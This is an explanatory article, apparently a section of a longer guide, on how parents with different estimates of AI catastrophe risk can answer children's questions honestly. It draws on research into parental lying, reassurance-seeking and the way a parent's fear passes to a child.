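The most detailed wording anyone suggested in the discussion was about family size. A commenter thought that resources might be limited in a future with advanced AI, and that parents should get children used to the idea of having only one child themselves. In the suggested speech, parents tell a six-year-old that they are glad they had all of their children, then add that "grown ups make mistakes too". Someone else objected that this assumed a lot. The first commenter still thought the prediction was right but conceded that it would be better to encourage children to be flexible about their plans.

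### When the parent expects worse

Other parents are much more frightened than Wise seems to be. In the EA Forum post *feelings about the end of the world*, a parent describes being brought to tears by *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. The parent most fears that their son might not reach adulthood. They were badly shaken when a friend's spouse was diagnosed with a condition that had a 1% chance of being fatal, and then reflected that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI might well be lower than 99%.

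The post is about the parent's feelings and doesn't describe telling the son anything. The parent finds it hard to discuss the subject even with adults, partly for fear of upsetting them, and worries about breaking down after thinking too long about the boy's future. Someone in that state may keep quiet simply because they couldn't get through the conversation.

It helps the parent to remember that the boy is happy and that it is good he has been alive at all. A friend also pointed out that if AI goes well, it could lengthen the boy's life so much that his expected lifespan, averaged over all possible outcomes, is longer than it would otherwise have been. The parent found this surprisingly reassuring. It would probably not comfort a child, because an average that includes a good chance of dying young reassures only people used to thinking in averages.

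The parent also says that imagining a husband's death is slightly less sad if they both die, but that this thought doesn't help when imagining the son's death. Wise had guessed that young children might find some comfort in everyone dying together. Both could be right, since a child mostly fears being left alone, while a parent can't bear the thought of the child's life being cut short. Parents who assume that a child shares their horror may therefore be responding to a fear the child doesn't have.

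A commenter named Ulf, who lectures on global catastrophes and has a two-year-old son, thinks about the danger every day but says it doesn't bother him very much. He thinks his son will more likely than not reach old age. The boy spent his first days in neonatal intensive care, when his odds were worse, and is now happy and healthy. Ulf believes knowing about the risks has made him more grateful for their time together. Because his son is so young, he doesn't yet have to decide what to tell him.

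Liron Shapira, a father who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, gives a higher estimate than any of these parents. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 interview, he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at 50%. He defines doom as a future with less of value than the present, which could include outcomes where some people survive. He also sees about a 10% chance that AI will improve itself suddenly and uncontrollably within the next year or two.

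Shapira's beliefs have changed his life surprisingly little. He thinks people should have children when they would have had them anyway, since having them only makes sense assuming the world may not end. He still saves for retirement but is more willing to spend money now. Beyond that, he finds it hard to think of anything someone with his beliefs should do differently from day to day.

He says he could easily move the 50% up or down by tens of percentage points, and that he uses it partly to show how strongly he disagrees with people who put the chance at 0.01%. A regular listener can understand the number that way, but a twelve-year-old who finds it online will probably think of a coin toss.

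### Campaigners who want everyone to talk

Some campaigners want AI catastrophe to become a normal subject of conversation. John Sherman's podcast For Humanity says it is making the risk of extinction "kitchen-table conversation on every street". Sherman started it in late 2023, alarmed by what he had read about the danger, and it gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. When he joined the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, in 2025, the center announced that he would launch more podcasts to reach ordinary people, using humour and "parental instinct" among other things.

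The campaign has a good argument for openness among adults, who can vote and put pressure on politicians over the danger only if they know about it. But the argument doesn't cover how old a child should be before joining the conversation. A family that takes up Sherman's idea will have to decide whether to change the subject when a seven-year-old walks into the kitchen.

In January 2026 Shapira also appeared on the political commentator Steve Bannon's *War Room*, where, according to Doom Debates, the topics included raising children while having a high p(doom). The title of a Doom Debates livestream that May included "a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom)". This is a rare hint of a child's own view, but children that age are only beginning to reason about odds, so the number may mostly reflect what the child has heard adults say.

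Parents who campaign in public can't count on choosing when their children learn how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, because a child who can search for a parent's name online can find the estimate. It would be better for the child to hear it at home first, with the uncertainty explained.

Researchers at AI companies may face the same problem. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published his estimate of the risk, Axios reported that many people saw his post as a communications blunder or fear-based marketing. A colleague's teenage child could have read the post and the reactions to it, then asked why anyone would work there. An honest answer would have to cover the parent's reasons for taking the job as well as the risk.

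### Why they hold back

These parents' approaches don't closely match how dangerous they think AI is. Shapira puts the probability of doom at 50% but carries on much as before. Wise gives no number and mostly imagines normal futures, yet she takes her children out of school for trips. Mowshowitz takes the danger very seriously but is among the most reluctant to press it on a child.

Their reasons for saying little have more in common. Mowshowitz reasons that the child can't do anything with the information, and Wise's children didn't seem to grasp it. Several parents also believe that a happy childhood is good in itself, however long the child lives. In community discussions about whether to have children, parents have objected strongly to the idea that a child's happiness is hollow without a long future. They remember enjoying books and games as children without thinking about the future.

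The first two reasons are convincing when the child is five but weaken as the child gets older. A sixteen-year-old can follow the argument about misalignment, write to a politician, or decide to study something that might help. If parents keep waiting to be asked, their teenager may also ask a chatbot first.

A happy present still matters as children get older, but it is no longer a clear reason for parents to keep quiet about AI. Wise travels more because life might be short, and Shapira does things he would otherwise put off. A seventeen-year-old deciding whether to spend the next ten years training for one profession might want to make a similar adjustment. If her parents have changed their own plans because of AI and haven't told her why, they have in effect made part of that decision for her.

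## How can a parent answer when a child asks whether AI will kill everyone?

An eight-year-old once asked a father whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime. He said "definitely not," and when the child asked why, he explained that humans couldn't be extinct while the child was alive. The child said this wasn't reassuring.

Julia Wise told this story in an online discussion about AI as an example of her husband's approach, so the child was evidently one of theirs. Wallace (2025), in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, names the husband as Jeff. He works in biosecurity and pandemic detection, according to Briefly's summary of that article, so the subject can't have been new to him.

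Jeff's logic is sound, and he may have meant his answer as a joke. But it would still be true if the child were the last person on Earth, so it is unlikely to comfort a frightened child. It is a technicality that answers neither the child's factual question about what will happen to humanity nor the question about safety that is often behind it, such as "Will I get to grow up?" or "Will you be there?"

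No parent can know for certain whether AI will kill everyone, but a parent can tell a child whether anything dangerous is happening tonight and who is looking after them.

### Lying, and what only looks like it

Parents can answer honestly without telling a child everything, though they sometimes think their only other option is to lie. The example in the table is a parent who thinks there is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe.

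| What the parent does | Meaning | Sample answer | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Says something they believe is false, so that the child will believe it | "Scientists have proved it can't happen." | No |
| False reassurance | Says something comforting that they believe is untrue or can't know is true | "Everything will be fine, I promise." | No, even if everything does turn out fine |
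| Withholding | Leaves out something true | "Some people worry about that. I think it probably won't happen." | Yes, unless the child asks for the missing part and the parent denies it |
| Simplifying | Says something true in less detail | "People are trying to make sure computers do what we want." | Yes, if the details would add to the child's picture rather than overturn it |

False reassurance isn't always a lie, since a parent who has no idea how dangerous AI is may half believe it when they say "You'll be fine." A parent can also mislead a child without saying anything false. Jeff did this if his child took "Definitely not" to mean that there was nothing to fear.

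A parent can test an answer by imagining that the child learns, at twenty, what the parent believed at the time. The answer passes if she would think her parent had only spared her some details, rather than fooled her. The result depends on the parent's beliefs, so "I don't think that will happen" is true from someone who puts the risk at 10% but a lie from someone who puts it at 60%.

### What researchers know about parents' lies

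Psychologists call it "parenting by lying" when parents lie to influence their children's behaviour or feelings. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of threatening to call the police on a child who mistreats her sister, and of saying that a dead pet "went to live on a farm". Lying to calm a child's fear of AI is much like lying about the pet.

Such lies are very common. The psychologist Gail Heyman and her colleagues questioned 114 parents in the United States and 85 in China. *Study Shows Chinese Parents Lie to Their Children More* (UCSD Guardian, 2013) reports that 84% of the Americans and 98% of the Chinese had lied to make a child do what they wanted. *Parenting by lying and children's lying to parents* (Low, Kyeong and Setoh, 2024) reports that fewer, 67% of the Americans and 71% of the Chinese, had told white lies to make a child feel good. Parents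 were counted even if they had lied only once, so the figures don't show how often they lied. Parents also reported their own lies, and the British Psychological Society points out that the American parents were more educated, which makes the two countries harder to compare.

In an earlier study by Heyman's team, even the parents who most strongly promoted honesty told such lies (Callender, 2009, *Lies my parents told me*). Heyman doesn't object to all of them. She said that telling a two-year-old you don't like their drawing "is just cruel", but she wants parents to consider the alternatives before they lie.

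In *Follow the liar* (2014), Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver tested whether an adult's lie affects a child's honesty. They invited 186 children aged 3 to 7 to play a game. An experimenter told about half of them that there was a huge bowl of candy in the next room, then admitted that this was a trick to get them to play. In the game, the children identified hidden toys by their sounds. During a sound that matched no toy, the experimenter asked the child not to peek, left the room for 90 seconds, then came back and asked the child to tell the truth about whether they had peeked.

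UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* reports that about 60% of the five- to seven-year-olds who had not heard the lie peeked, and about 60% of those who peeked denied it. Of those who had heard the lie, nearly 80% peeked, and nearly 90% of the peekers denied it. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 36% of the first group both peeked and lied, compared with about 70% of the second. The lie made no difference to the three- and four-year-olds, who may not have recognised it as a lie.

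This is good evidence that a lie can affect children's behaviour for the next few minutes. But the liar was a stranger who confessed at once, and the lie was about candy. In Science News' *Telling kids lies may teach them to lie*, Carver said that a parent's lie could matter less, because the child has years of reasons to trust the parent, or hurt more, because it comes from someone so important. She guessed that it would matter less, but said she was speaking as a parent rather than from research.

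In a later experiment, reported in *When parents lie*, 105 parents told either a polite lie or the truth about an experimenter's drawing in front of their four- to eight-year-old. The experimenter then gave the child a disappointing present. Children who had heard their parent lie were no more likely to lie politely about the present than those who had heard the truth. These parents lied to someone else, and out of politeness, so the result is weak evidence about a child who finds out that a parent has lied to them about danger.

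Low, Kyeong and Setoh surveyed 564 Singaporean parents and their 11- and 12-year-olds. Children who reported more white lies from their parents also lied more to their parents, but only if they didn't fully believe those white lies. The children also believed white lies less than lies meant to make them behave. Comforting lies may therefore be the kind children this age see through most easily, though the researchers asked about lies such as "Good job!" after a poor effort. A survey also can't show whether parents' lies lead to children's lies or the reverse.

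*Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* (Santos, Zanette and colleagues, 2017) found that young women who remembered more kinds of parental lies also lied more to their parents as adults. The study included only 50 women, and the lies they remembered accounted for 8% of the variation in how much they lied to their parents. Someone who gets on badly with her parents may also remember more of their lies.

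Most of this research is about small matters. The stronger reason not to lie about AI is that the child can easily find out. A parent can say for years that a pet went to live on a farm, but a ten-year-old who is told "No expert believes that" can disprove it with one search.

### A parent who puts the risk at 10%

Suppose a parent thinks there is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within ten years, close to Evan Hubinger's published estimate, and their child asks, "Is AI going to kill everyone?" If the child is five, the parent could say:

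> "I don't think so. Some grown-ups worry that computers could get dangerous one day, and people are working to stop that. It isn't happening now. You're safe here tonight, and I'm looking after you."

This parent can truthfully say, "You're safe here tonight." If the 10% were spread evenly over ten years, the chance for any one night would be about 1 in 36,500. The chance for tonight is probably much lower, because today's systems still lack abilities that a catastrophe would require. Parents tell children they are safe at night without being any surer that there won't be a fire or a burglary.

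The answer leaves out the number and the ten years, which a five-year-old can't use. It also leaves out that many of the people trying to stop the danger work for AI companies. The child may next ask, "Is Alexa going to kill us?" or "Will you die?" To the first, the parent can say that the speaker in the kitchen answers questions and plays songs and can't come and get anybody. To the second, the parent can say, "Everybody dies one day, but I expect to be here for a long, long time." A parent who puts the risk at 10% can say that honestly.

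A nine-year-old can hear more about the disagreement:

> "I think it probably won't, but nobody knows for sure. Some companies are trying to build AI that's much cleverer than people, and they don't yet know how to make sure it would always do what we want. Some experts think that could end very badly, and others think we'll fix the problems as we go along. I think about it sometimes, and I still expect that you'll grow up."

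This answer also leaves out the number, because a nine-year-old could easily misunderstand it. She will probably ask, "But it could happen?" The parent can truthfully give a short answer: "Yes, it could. I think it's much more likely that it won't." She has noticed what "probably" means, so changing the answer to "no" would teach her not to trust the rest. If she asks when, the parent can say that nobody knows, and that some people think it could be within ten years and others think never.

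At fifteen, the parent has little reason to leave out the number:

> "My guess is about one in ten over the next ten years. It's only a guess, and people who know far more than I do say anything from almost zero to almost certain. It frightens me sometimes. But I think we'll probably get through it, and I'm planning on you being 25. What have you read about it?"

This answer leaves out the frightening scenes the parent has imagined. The teenager didn't ask for them, and they wouldn't help explain the risk. The teenager will probably ask, "Then how can you just carry on as normal?" The parent might say that worrying through dinner wouldn't make anyone safer, and that they think the family will most likely still need its ordinary life. If they have changed their plans because of AI, this is the time to say so.

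A parent who puts the risk at 60% can't honestly say "I don't think so" or "probably not". With a five-year-old, they can leave out the first sentence of the sample answer and keep the rest. To a teenager, they could say, "I'm very worried about it, and I hope I'm wrong. Plenty of people who know more than me think I am."

### A parent who thinks the risk is negligible

A parent who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched can honestly give a more comforting answer, but may be tempted to just dismiss the question. A child who is told "Don't be silly" learns that the parent finds the question foolish, but is still frightened.

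| Age | A truthful answer | What it leaves out, and why | A likely next question, and a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "No, I don't think that's going to happen. It's a scary thing to hear, though. Who told you about it?" | That some experts disagree, because a five-year-old can't judge between experts | "But Max said it will!" "Maybe Max heard somebody say that. I think they've got it wrong." |
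| 9 | "I really don't think so. Some clever people do worry about it. I think we'd notice smaller problems first and fix them. But I can see why it scared you." | The experts' percentages, because they sound like measurements | "What if you're wrong?" "I could be. That's why I'm glad other people are checking." |
| 15 | "I think the chance is tiny, and I can tell you why. But Geoffrey Hinton says 10 to 20%, and he knows more about AI than I do, so don't just take my word for it. Which part worries you?" | The parent's irritation with people who post about doom, because it would turn the talk into an argument about them | "Why would the people who build it say it's dangerous?" "I think most of them mean it. I just think they're mistaken." |

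These answers are close to the flat "That's not going to happen" that Dr. Laura and others reject, but they present the parent's opinion as an opinion and take the fear seriously. A parent who shares Karnal and Kreiter's optimism can also mention what is going well with AI, but probably not in the first sentence, where it can sound like a change of subject.

It isn't true that only cranks or salesmen believe in the danger, though saying so may reassure a nine-year-old. Once she learns that Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, takes the danger seriously, she may doubt her parent's other reasons for being calm, including the good ones.

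### Harder questions

When an answer has almost reassured a child, the child often asks, "Do you promise?" Parents can't promise what will happen to the world, but they can promise what they themselves will do. A parent could say, "I can't promise that, because nobody can. I can promise to look after you, and to tell you the truth when you ask me." The parent has to mean it, because the child may ask a harder question next week.

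A child who has seen figures online may ask for the parent's own estimate. A parent who believes 10% and says 1% is lying, even though both figures are guesses, because the child asked what the parent believes. It helps to give both halves of the estimate: "One in ten that it happens, so nine in ten that it doesn't." Parents who have never settled on a number can say so rather than borrow someone else's.

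A child may also ask "Why are people building it?", as Axios found many adults asking in September 2026. A parent could tell a nine-year-old that AI can do useful things, such as helping to look for new medicines, and that companies hope to make a lot of money from it. Some of the builders also believe that if they stopped, somebody less careful would carry on. If the child says this is a bad reason, the parent can agree. An older child may ask why nobody makes them stop. A parent can truthfully answer that some politicians and AI company employees are pushing for a slowdown, while other politicians are afraid of falling behind other countries.

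For some parents the hardest question is "Is your job making it worse?" An accountant who uses a chatbot can say "Hardly at all." An engineer who trains AI models might have to say, "It might be. I took the job because I thought I could help make it safer, and I still ask myself whether I was right." That explanation is only worth giving if it's true. A teenager may then ask why the parent doesn't leave. The parent can point out that people who consider the danger serious disagree about what to do. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, for example, while Hubinger stayed. The parent still has to give their own reasons, which can include "We need the money" if that is one of them.

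A child who asks "Why should I do my homework?" may be in despair or may just want to avoid the work. A parent who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years can answer that there is a 90% chance it won't happen, and that the child will then be an adult whose schooling matters. Mowshowitz similarly argues to adults that living a normal life keeps their options open if the future turns out to be fairly normal, and is better for them psychologically.

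Homework is harder to justify if AI takes over much of the work people do now. Wise points out in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that even in 1750 it would have been too early to stop training children as blacksmiths, because factories took a long time to replace the trade. One parent who replied to her thought school was worthwhile if children were happy there and gained a sense of mastery among their friends. Another argued that education would be worth having for its own sake, because people whose labour nobody needs will want something to do with their minds. A fourteen-year-old may find that more convincing than a promise about careers. If she says she can't see the point of anything, though, the problem is bigger than homework.

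### When the same question comes back every night

In reassurance seeking, a child repeatedly asks the same anxious question and feels only brief relief. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* compares this to compulsive checking in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), such as going back many times to a locked door. Asking has an added appeal because it can shift the responsibility for preventing harm to someone else.

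Reassurance keeps the pattern going. A child has a frightening thought and asks about it, the parent says it will be all right, and the fear drops. The child learns that asking brings relief, but doesn't find out that the fear would have faded without an answer, so the next frightening thought leads to the same question. In a case report, *Co-occurring autism spectrum disorder (Level One) and obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a therapist asks a teenager called Alex whether it helps when their mother says "It will be ok." Alex sometimes feels better, but not for long, and their mother ends up repeating it.

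Psychologists use the term "family accommodation" for changes relatives make to their own behavior to spare a child from anxiety. Repeated reassurance is one form, and *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety* (2026) lists others, such as speaking for the child. Children with more severe anxiety tend to have families who accommodate more. That is consistent with accommodation making anxiety worse, but very anxious children also demand more of it.

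Reassuring a child about AI is especially hard, partly because an honest parent can't say "definitely not", and an anxious child may keep returning to the word "probably". But a false "definitely" would be unlikely to end the questions, since a child can always think of another reason to doubt it.

SPACE, the parent programme that Eli Lebowitz and his colleagues developed for childhood anxiety, aims to break the pattern by changing what the parents do. The child doesn't meet the therapist. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the protocol for a Dutch study, sets out 12 weekly one-hour sessions. Parents first learn to respond supportively, by showing that they accept the fear and have confidence in the child. They then look at all the ways they accommodate the anxiety, choose one to reduce, and tell the child about the plan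 in a letter. They stick to the plan until it works, then choose another.

For a child who asks about AI every bedtime, the letter might read:

> "We've noticed the worry about AI comes back most nights. We know it feels horrible. We've answered the same question many times, but answering only helps for a little while. From Monday, if it comes up again at bedtime, we'll say, 'That's the worry, and we know you can handle it,' and give you a hug. If you think of a new question, you can ask us after school and we'll answer it."

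Without the last sentence, parents could use the method to avoid a subject they dislike. Parents need to have given a proper answer before they stop repeating it, and writing such a letter to a child who has asked twice makes no sense.

In the main trial, independent evaluators who didn't know which treatment each child had received judged that 87.5% of children improved significantly after SPACE, compared with 75.5% after cognitive behavioural therapy (Newswise, *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*). This doesn't mean that SPACE is better, because Lebowitz and his colleagues designed the trial to test whether it was at least about as good, and anxiety questionnaires showed equal improvement. Parents in the SPACE group also accommodated their children's anxiety much less, according to Medical Xpress' *New way to combat childhood anxiety* (2019).

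The trial compared two treatments, so it can't show how many children would have improved without either. *Tele-SPACE* later studied 50 mothers who took the programme in groups by video. Both children and mothers were less anxious afterwards, but the study had no comparison group. The children in these studies had diagnosed disorders. For a child who has been anxious for only a couple of weeks, the supportive response is probably worth using without the rest of the programme.

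### When to get help

Being upset for a few evenings after hearing that everyone might die is a normal reaction. A doctor, school counsellor or child psychologist should see a child whose fear lasts for weeks or takes over ordinary life, whatever the parents think of AI. Signs include:

- refusing school, or having frequent stomach aches or headaches on school mornings
- sleeping or eating badly for more than about two weeks
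- giving up friends, games or hobbies they used to enjoy
- asking the same question or checking the news many times a day, and becoming very distressed if they can't
- panic attacks, or a new unwillingness to be apart from a parent
- unusual anger or aggression
- in a teenager, dropping all plans because there will be no future, or using alcohol or drugs to stop thinking about it

Parents who share the fear may excuse these signs because the child seems to be reacting sensibly to real danger. But a child who hasn't slept properly for a month needs help even if the danger is real. Lebowitz warned in Medical Xpress that severe anxiety damages children and in some cases leads to suicide. If a child talks about wanting to die, harming themselves, or having no reason to stay alive, parents should stay with them and call a crisis line or a doctor the same day, or the emergency services if the child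 is in immediate danger.

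## How does a parent's own fear reach a child, and what helps?

Children whose parents have had an anxiety disorder are two to three times as likely as other children to develop one. Nimphy, Mitrou and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Parental Verbal Threat Information in Children’s Fear Acquisition*, attribute about a third of the differences in children's anxiety to genes. They also cite a study of twins and their children in which the environment accounted for most of the anxiety that passed from parent to child.

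A frightened parent can affect a child by what they say, by how they visibly react, and by becoming less warm and attentive. Psychologists have run experiments on each of these routes, but with unfamiliar animals, toys and stressful speeches rather than AI.

### What the parent says

Psychologists call telling a child that something is dangerous "verbal threat information". Its effect is hard to isolate in ordinary life, because a child who fears dogs has usually seen a dog as well as heard about one. So Andy Field, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, and his colleagues told children about creatures they had never come across. They asked the children how frightening a creature seemed, gave them some information about it, then asked again.

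Field, Argyris and Knowles, in *Who's afraid of the big bad wolf*, gave children aged seven to nine information about two monsters in either a video or a story. Only the story changed how dangerous the children thought the monsters were. In a second experiment, a teacher, an adult stranger or another child gave the information, and only the adults changed the children's beliefs.

Later experiments used real animals that the children didn't know, such as the cuscus, a marsupial. *The effects of verbal information and approach-avoidance training on children's fear-related responses* (Lester, Lisk and colleagues, 2015) describes a common design, in which a child hears something nice about one animal and something threatening about another, so that researchers can compare the same child's feelings about the two. Some experimenters also tell the child that the animal is inside a box with a curtain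 over the hole, and time how long the child takes to reach in.

The effects can last. In one of the Sussex experiments, children aged 6 to 8 and 12 to 13 heard threatening information, positive information or nothing about three animals. Their attitudes shifted to match the information, and the shift persisted for up to six months. They also avoided the animal they had been told was dangerous. The younger children formed stronger automatic associations between the animal and danger, but the two age groups reported nearly the same level of fear.

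Frightening information has a large effect on a child's fear when it comes from the child's own parent. Nimphy, Mitrou and colleagues combined ten experiments in which parents said something frightening about an unfamiliar animal, person or situation. On average, children who heard the warning scored 1.26 standard deviations higher on fear than children who didn't. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical child who heard the warning was more afraid than about nine in ten of those who didn't. In most of the experiments, the parent gave the warning only once.

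Most of the studies measured fear by asking the child, and other measures often gave different results. In one study, parents told 68 children aged four to six about a stranger. Children who heard something threatening said they were more afraid, but their heart rates and behaviour towards the stranger didn't reliably differ from the other children's. A child may believe that something is dangerous without feeling much fear of it.

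AI also differs from a cuscus because children already know it and many use it every day. The closest match is probably four surveys about Covid-19 or swine flu, which were invisible threats that parents were still trying to understand. Children whose parents said more about the danger were more afraid of the virus. But frightened children may have asked more questions, and families in badly affected places had more reason both to talk and to be afraid. Across all seven studies of ordinary family life, including these four, the average effect was 0.70, considerably smaller than in the experiments.

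One gloomy remark is also unlikely to give a child a phobia. When Merckelbach and colleagues interviewed children with a severe fear of spiders, only about 5% traced it to something frightening they had heard, and none of their parents did. This may be an underestimate because people forget mild remarks, but about half of the children seemed to have always been afraid.

Children's fear probably depends on how threatening the words are. In *The Cuscus has White Teeth*, a New Zealand thesis, 29 children aged seven to ten heard ambiguous information about an animal and 32 heard threatening information. The ambiguous information had no influence on their fear. The study is small, but it is mildly reassuring for parents who say "Some people worry about that, and I think it probably won't happen", which is much less threatening than "It bites." Nobody seems to have tested a warning that comes with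 an honest account of how unlikely or disputed the danger is.

Anxious parents may find it harder to keep to the milder version. Muris and colleagues found that they made more negative statements to their children about an unfamiliar animal than calmer parents did. A parent who has spent the evening reading about superintelligence may think they are giving a balanced summary when they aren't. (Robert Coles's disputed claim about the children of antinuclear activists would fit with this.)

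Frightening a child is not necessarily wrong. Children who learn from their parents to fear snakes and traffic are safer because they stay away from them, but a child who fears superintelligence has nothing to stay away from.

### What the child sees

Babies use their parents' reactions to judge danger before they can understand a warning. Between about 10 and 14 months, they begin to look at a parent when they meet something strange, which psychologists call social referencing. Researchers can study this with the visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a pattern underneath that makes one half look like a sudden drop. The baby can safely crawl across the glass but doesn't know that. In an experiment by Sorce and colleagues, one-year-olds whose mothers looked frightened were more upset and less willing to cross.

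*Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* (Nimphy, Venetikidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies of children up to the age of two and a half, most of which used strange toys or strangers. On average, a parent's fear raised children's fear by 0.39 standard deviations and their avoidance of the object or person by 0.46. However, only 6 of the 17 studies that measured fear found an effect on fear, and 11 of the 21 that measured avoidance found an effect on avoidance.

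It is also unclear whether a mother's or a father's facial expression matters more. One of the studies found an effect only when the father was anxious, and another found an effect only for mothers.

Older children still react to faces. *Intergenerational Transmission of Anxious Information Processing Biases* (Aktar, 2022) describes an experiment in which Dunne and Askew showed children aged six to ten pictures of unfamiliar animals next to photographs of people. The children found an animal more frightening when the face beside it looked afraid rather than happy. Both parents' and strangers' faces had this effect.

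A parent's words seem to have a larger effect than a parent's facial expressions, but the comparison isn't fair. The studies of facial expressions were mostly of babies and toddlers, while the studies of words were mostly of schoolchildren. In several of the studies of words, the parents also looked or acted frightened.

When a parent is afraid of AI, the child often can't see the cause, whereas a baby on the visual cliff can connect her mother's face with the drop in front of her. A six-year-old who sees her father go pale over his phone knows only that something is wrong, and may decide that somebody is ill or that her parents are separating. No experiment has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason for the father to say something about what upset him.

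A parent's stress can also pass to a child more directly. Sara Waters, a developmental psychologist at Washington State University, told Healio that she and her colleagues had found that mothers pass physiological stress to their 12-month-olds (*Parents may transmit suppressed stress to children*, 2020). Waters and her colleagues also report that a relaxed mother and her baby can settle into a shared state of physical calm.

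### Warmth, attention and the cost of hiding fear

A worried parent may say nothing frightening and still give the child less attention. *The Impact of Parental Stress on Italian Adolescents' Internalizing Symptoms* cites research by Spinelli and colleagues in which parents who were more stressed by Covid-19 were less involved in their children's activities. A difficult child or a cramped flat could explain both the stress and the lower involvement, but a parent who keeps checking the news could easily miss what a child is saying.

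Many parents try to protect their children by hiding what they feel, which psychologists call emotional suppression. Waters, Helena Karnilowicz and their colleagues tested suppression with just over 100 parents from the San Francisco area, nearly half of them fathers, and their children aged 7 to 11.

To upset the parents, the researchers had each one give a five-minute speech about themselves and answer questions for another five minutes while two evaluators frowned, shook their heads and crossed their arms. They then randomly divided the parents into two groups. They told one group to act naturally with their child, as they would at home, and the other to behave so that the child "DOES NOT KNOW that you are feeling anything at all".

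Each pair then spent six minutes discussing something they often argued about and another six building a Lego model. Only the child could see the pictures, and only the parent could touch the bricks. Raters watched the recordings without knowing which group each parent was in. *Keep It to Yourself?* (Waters, Karnilowicz and colleagues, 2020) covers the discussion, and *Not in Front of the Kids* (Karnilowicz, Waters and Mendes, 2019) covers the Lego task.

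| What the raters scored | Scale | Parent acted naturally | Parent hid feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth during the argument | 1–5 | 3.11 | 2.04 |
| Engagement during the argument | 1–5 | 3.66 | 3.23 |
| Warmth while building | 1–9 | 4.29 | 3.02 |
| Responsiveness while building | 1–9 | 6.01 | 5.28 |
| Positive mood while building | 1–9 | 3.07 | 2.21 |
| Quality of the relationship | 1–9 | 5.90 | 4.56 |
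| Parent's guidance | 0–3 | 2.16 | 1.79 |

The first five rows are averages for parents and children together. The children also became less warm during the argument, though nobody had asked them to hide anything. Hiding feelings did not make parents or children more critical during the argument or more negative while building, so the pairs seemed flat rather than unhappy.

Waters and colleagues also used sensors to measure how hard the body's stress system was driving the heart in each 30-second interval. A mother's stress in one interval predicted her child's stress in the next when she was hiding her feelings during the argument, but not when she acted naturally. Children didn't pick up stress from their fathers in either group, but fathers who hid their feelings picked it up from their children.

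Waters and colleagues had not expected the result for fathers and could only guess at its cause. The result for mothers depends on about 28 women who hid their feelings, and it appeared only during the argument, not during the building or the free play that followed. The two papers also describe the same families, so they aren't independent evidence. The loss of warmth is better supported, because raters saw it in both tasks.

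### Should a frightened parent show it?

These experiments didn't test whether parents should let their children see that they are afraid, or calmly acknowledge it. Waters and colleagues suggest that parents may do best to acknowledge their emotions to their children rather than hide them, and that may well be right. But the comparison group was told only to act naturally, and the researchers don't know whether those parents mentioned the speech, took a deep breath or forgot about it. No parents were asked to look frightened, or to say calmly, "I had a hard time just now."

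Most parents also hide much less than the instruction required. A mother who followed it had to hide every emotion, so she couldn't smile when her child found the right brick. *Parenting stress spirals and a gendered labour division over the Christmas holidays* describes the everyday version, in which parents conceal irritation or exhaustion but still show warmth, patience and enthusiasm. This may be easier on the child than a blank face, although it must be tiring for the parent. In a diary study that Karnilowicz and colleagues cite, parents rated themselves as less responsive on the days when they hid more of their feelings.

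The parents had finished the speech before they saw their children again, and it hadn't threatened the children. A parent who hides a fear that their child will not grow up is in a different situation, because the fear is about the child and could last for years.

Together with the studies of frightened faces, the results support naming a feeling calmly more than showing it at full strength. A parent who sobs over the news shows the child a frightening face and quite possibly says frightening things, while one who pretends to feel nothing may become distant. Saying "I'm a bit worried today, and I'm all right" is a compromise that avoids both problems and fits the evidence, but no one has shown that it works.

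### What a parent can do

Parents can usually help by dealing with their own fear before talking to the child. One way is reappraisal, which means changing how they think about a situation. In *Determinants of Maternal Emotion Socialization*, mothers who relied more on reappraisal responded more supportively to their children's emotions, while those who relied more on suppression, or hiding their reactions, tended to dismiss their children's emotions. The link held after accounting for the mothers' anxiety and depression, but it is only a correlation.

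A parent can reappraise the risk from AI and still think it is serious. They can remind themselves that a 10% chance of catastrophe is somebody's guess, that nothing will be decided tonight, or that the child is happy now.

The best evidence that working with the parent helps the child is the trial by Comer and colleagues on terrorism news. The children of trained mothers thought the threat was smaller, but we can't tell from the trial how much the mothers' calm contributed.

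A frightened parent also needs another adult to talk to, such as a partner, a friend or an online group. A late phone call is better than a conversation in the car, where the child can overhear from the back seat. An adult can hear "I don't think she'll get to be twenty" and argue with it or just listen. Some parents, including one who wrote about *AI 2027* on the EA Forum, keep quiet because they don't want to frighten their friends either. They could start by asking, "Is it all right if I talk about something grim?"

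In Field's experiments, children believed frightening things that an adult told them, which is a reason to keep these conversations and the news out of earshot. But those adults were speaking to the child, and researchers haven't tested what happens when a child overhears half of a conversation. Overhearing it might frighten a child less because it wasn't meant for them, or more because they can't ask about it.

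Once a child has heard something, keeping quiet may not help. After the murder of the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh, Buijzen and colleagues asked children aged 8 to 12 how much of the coverage they had seen and how they felt about it. Among the 8- to 10-year-olds, watching the news was less strongly linked to fear if their parents had helped them understand it, and more strongly linked if their parents had restricted what they watched. This doesn't show that restriction caused the fear, because the parents of the most frightened children may have been the quickest to turn off the television. But a parent who turns off a report about AI when a child walks in should probably ask what the child heard.

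When the parent's worry is already visible, they can name it without asking the child for comfort. A parent might say:

> "You've probably noticed I'm quiet. I read something in the news that worried me. You haven't done anything wrong, and it isn't your job to cheer me up. I'm going to ring Aunt Jo about it later. Do you want to help me with the pasta?"

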